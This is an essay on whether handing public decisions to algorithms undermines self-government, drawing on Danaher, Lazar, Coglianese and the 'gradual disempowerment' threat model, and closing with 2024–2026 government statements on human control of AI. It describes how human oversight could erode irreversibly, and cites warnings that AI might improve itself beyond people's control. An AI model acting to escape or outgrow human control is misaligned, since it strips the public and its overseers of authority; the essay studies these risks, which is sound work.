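Suppose a state hands its benefit claims, tax audits and bail hearings to machines, one after another, and each machine first passes a fair test against the officials it replaces. The state makes fewer wrong decisions. Citizens might still object that they no longer control the powers they live under. People in a well-run colony can make the same complaint, because they may want to run their own affairs even if a foreign governor runs them better.

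This objection still applies when the machine decides better than a person would. But it concerns the whole arrangement, so it may not require a person to decide each claim.

### Rule by systems that citizens can't follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean government organised around computer algorithms, even when officials still sign the decisions. He argues that public decision-making is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by making both harder.

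The first premise is that good results are not enough. If they were, Danaher says, we might have to accept cruel treatment of witnesses whenever it led to more accurate decisions. He also thinks results matter, so a large improvement in them might be worth some loss of participation.

To support the second premise, Danaher describes Amazon warehouses where software puts each new item wherever there is shelf space. Workers know that the purpose is efficiency, but they need the software to find anything. He fears that public administration could start with systems that are easy to follow and end up the same way. He thinks citizens should be able to examine and criticise the factors a tax program uses to pick out likely evaders, as well as know its purpose. Trade secrets, models that learn their own rules, and programs built on top of other programs all make that difficult.

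Danaher doubts that human review would solve the problem. Reviewers might not understand the system either, and if a few experts did, everyone else would have to take their word for it. He accepts that we already defer to experts, but thinks we should stop if we can. This standard is very demanding. Few voters can explain how their central bank sets interest rates, and most of us don't think this alone makes a government illegitimate.

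Danaher also considered giving every citizen an AI assistant to interpret the systems that govern them. Anyone can now ask a language model to explain a benefits letter, but his worries about this still apply, because citizens would depend on whoever built the assistant and might simply believe what it told them.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) questions whether opacity is the real problem. It argues that opaque government is illegitimate because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of duties owed to the public. Algorithms don't seem to have such duties, so the argument doesn't easily apply to them. But the officials who choose and deploy an algorithm do have duties to the public, and citizens can ask who gave them the right to use it.

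### Who gave permission?

In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) argues that people with power over others must justify what they use it for, how they use it, and their right to hold it. Good results justify only what the power is used for. The power still puts the freedom of those subject to it at risk, places them in an unequal relationship, and may leave them living under terms they didn't help set. Very good results might outweigh these objections but wouldn't remove them.

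During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, governments wanted phone apps to help trace people's contacts. The apps worked well only with a system designed by Apple and Google, which protected privacy by not creating a central record of contacts. Without that record, the apps couldn't help human contact tracers. The companies may have struck the right balance between privacy and public health, but Lazar thinks the decision belonged to the public health authorities of democracies.

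People also need to be able to see the power they are authorising. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret computer draw and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up some litter but can't prove that they have the authority to do so, so Lazar thinks the town has failed to grant it. He concludes that those who govern must be able to explain their decisions well enough for a reasonably competent citizen to check that they have authority and are using it properly.

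They owe this explanation mainly to the political community, and it can cover a whole system instead of each decision. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), Lazar thinks the explanation must reveal the system's decision rules and show that the training data are suitable evidence, that the process is robust, and that the system can make the right decisions for the right reasons.

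A legislature could meet these conditions and still let software settle every benefit claim. Lazar compares authorisation to consent, which people can withdraw, so the legislature would need to be able to withdraw its permission.

His argument applies less clearly to private lenders. One lender among fifty hardly governs anyone, but a company whose credit score all fifty relied on would come closer to governing.

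### Can existing law cope?

The American legal scholar Cary Coglianese thinks administrative law, which controls what government agencies do, can already accommodate an automated state. American courts have never required agencies to explain every detail of their reasoning. An official who fines a food company for storing perishable food too warm must show that the thermometer was accurate, but needn't explain exactly how it works. Similarly, an agency could describe its model's purpose and data, and show that the model does at least as well as the process it replaces.

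Coglianese thinks automation could make government more democratic. Legislatures rely on thousands of officials to carry out their laws, and officials don't always do what the legislature wanted. A 2011 study found that in one US Social Security office, some judges granted disability benefits in fewer than 10% of cases and others in more than 90%. A model would apply one standard to everyone, and someone would have to state its goal precisely enough to express in mathematics.

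Coglianese worries that such a state might lack empathy. He would have courts consider a right to human empathy instead of a right to a human decision. The right to empathy could include a chance to be heard by a person.

The thermometer comparison has a weakness. Everyone agrees on what a thermometer should measure, but somebody has to decide what counts as too disabled to work. If engineers settle this when they choose a model's training data, elected representatives may never notice. Coglianese's argument relies on the people who design and oversee these systems remaining accountable to the public.

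### Taking authority back

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that the public could lose the power to hold anyone accountable, even if nobody set out to take it away. Governments serve people partly because of elections, but also because they need workers to pay taxes, officials to apply the law, and soldiers, who might refuse an order. Machines could take over each of these roles for good reasons. But a government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less need to please voters, as already happens in some states funded by oil revenue.

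A benefits agency with 200 caseworkers in four equal teams might replace one team each year with software that makes fewer mistakes. After the first year, the remaining 150 caseworkers could run the whole agency again if each did a third more work. After the second year, each would have to do twice as much, and after the third, four times as much. Although each replacement reduced mistakes, after the fourth year the agency would have no caseworkers left and couldn't take its authority back. It would also have lost its independent source of information about claims, and the supplier could raise its prices because it would know the agency couldn't leave.

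The risk also adds up across a society. If each of ten handovers independently has a 5% chance of being irreversible, the chance that people could reverse all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

Kulveit and colleagues think the risks are connected, because solving one problem can worsen another. If AI takes people's jobs, for example, the state could support them with money from AI companies. That would leave people dependent on a state that no longer needed them. Companies and countries that insist on human oversight may also lose out to competitors that don't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect rules requiring human oversight to be mostly stopgaps.

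Most of the practical reasons for human authority get weaker as machines improve, but this one gets stronger, because better machines leave less reason to keep people who could take over from them.

#### How convincing is the argument?

Nobody has observed a society losing control in this way, and the forecast depends on several trends continuing together. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Mass unemployment or a political backlash could interrupt it. Governments also sometimes reverse course. After less than two years, Michigan stopped letting MiDAS make fraud findings on its own, although the state still had staff who could take over.

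People can also depend on a machine without being ruled by it. No large city could go back to carrying its water in buckets, but residents can still control the supply if they can replace the managers and change the rules. Likewise, the benefits agency might not need 200 caseworkers in reserve if it could switch to another supplier within a month.

Another objection is that voters might want to hand decisions over to software. If 70% of them prefer it to officials, a permanent requirement for human authority would overrule them in the name of self-government. This seems to me a good objection to requiring a human decision in every case, but it is a weaker objection to requiring that voters be able to reverse the handover, because an irreversible one would also bind people who were too young to vote on it. Parliaments already let central banks set interest rates, but they can take that power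 back.

### Keeping the goals, the limits and the way out

These arguments fit the proposal by Li and colleagues that people should permanently control a system's purposes and standards while machines handle individual cases. Trading firms already work somewhat like this, since people set the limits within which programs trade. For this to be self-government, the public or its representatives would need to control the goals and limits and be able to withdraw the machine's authority.

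*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. It argues that losing control at a lower level does not necessarily mean losing it at a higher one. A legislature could therefore stop controlling individual benefit claims and still control the benefits system.

Chin and colleagues name four things that control requires. The table shows how they might help us tell whether the legislature's authority is real.

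| What control requires | Sign that authority is real | Sign that it is nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and changing goals | Ministers sometimes adopt a policy that the system didn't suggest | Ministers only choose among options the system drafts |
| Noticing problems, deciding what to do and acting | Auditors survey claimants themselves | All the figures on wrong refusals come from the software under review |
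| Enough capacity to cope with surprises | Staff or another supplier could keep payments going | Nobody dares to switch the software off |
| Parts of the system working towards compatible goals | The contract rewards correct decisions | The contract rewards refusals |

The legislature could also test its authority by changing a rule. Suppose it raises the savings limit for a benefit, and an independent survey finds that 10,000 more families now qualify and have applied. If 9,500 of them are receiving payments three months later, the legislature's decision is working. If only 2,000 are, and nobody can find out why or fix it, the legislature has little real authority over that rule.

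A right to switch the software off needs testing too. The agency could run one region without it for two weeks a year. If staff decided 10,000 claims in that time and got 5% wrong, compared with 2% for the software, the test would cause 300 extra mistakes. The agency could run the software in the background and use its answers to correct many of them afterwards. Such a test may be acceptable for benefits, but it would be much harder to justify in an intensive care unit.

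Some people can also have real authority while others have it only in name. Chin and colleagues stress that control always belongs to someone in particular. A minister who can change the software overnight may be in control while voters can't find out what changed. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking, for example, how complex laws have become and whether democratic processes still affect results.

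For some decisions, control over the rules may not be enough. A jury can acquit someone under a law it thinks unjust, and a soldier can refuse to fire on protesters. Kulveit and colleagues regard this freedom to refuse orders as a check on governments. A machine that always followed lawful instructions might make fewer mistakes by every official measure, but it would remove that check. This is a self-government argument for keeping people in some individual decisions, especially those involving force, even if machines become better at them. The argument has limits, because soldiers have taken part in massacres and jurors have acquitted murderers out of prejudice.

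### Where governments have drawn a line

Governments have begun to reserve some decisions about force for people. On 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House's account of their meeting set no end date and no standard that a machine could meet to take over the decision. It didn't explain why human control was needed, though it also mentioned the risks of military AI. The statement isn't a treaty, and it doesn't rule out AI advising the people who decide.

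A requirement that people keep the final say over nuclear war could last indefinitely even if it were based only on the risk of error, because there are too few past decisions to test a machine on, and one mistake could kill millions of people.

Rules for other weapons are less settled. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Experts have two years to write a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be binding, so the agreement doesn't yet permanently reserve any decision for people. In 2019, the countries in these talks endorsed a principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on using weapons, because accountability can't pass to machines. That reason applies however accurate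 the machines are. But a commander can answer for a weapon without choosing each target, so the principle doesn't clearly require human approval of every attack.

On 30 November 2026, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must "always retain control over AI systems", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. "Always" makes this a permanent requirement, but the main reason he gave could be temporary. Citing a letter from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that studies AI risks, Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself in ways people couldn't fully understand or be sure of controlling. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute as saying there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially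 more capable systems. Better techniques, with evidence that they worked, would answer that concern.

10 Downing Street also quotes Burnham as saying that AI's future must be "shaped by elected governments serving the public". This is an argument from self-government, and it would still apply if AI were safe.

The first of the four guardrails in Burnham's proposal says that AI should do what we want, and that we should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. The proposal doesn't ask for a person to decide each case, so it is closer to having humans on the loop or in command. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that he wants human control "at every level" of AI development. A welfare agency could meet these demands even if its software decided every claim.

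US President Donald Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. He wrote in September that the only control AI needs is a strong and smart president, WSOC-TV reports. That would be human control, but human control alone is not enough for self-government, since a president whom nobody could vote out would also provide it.
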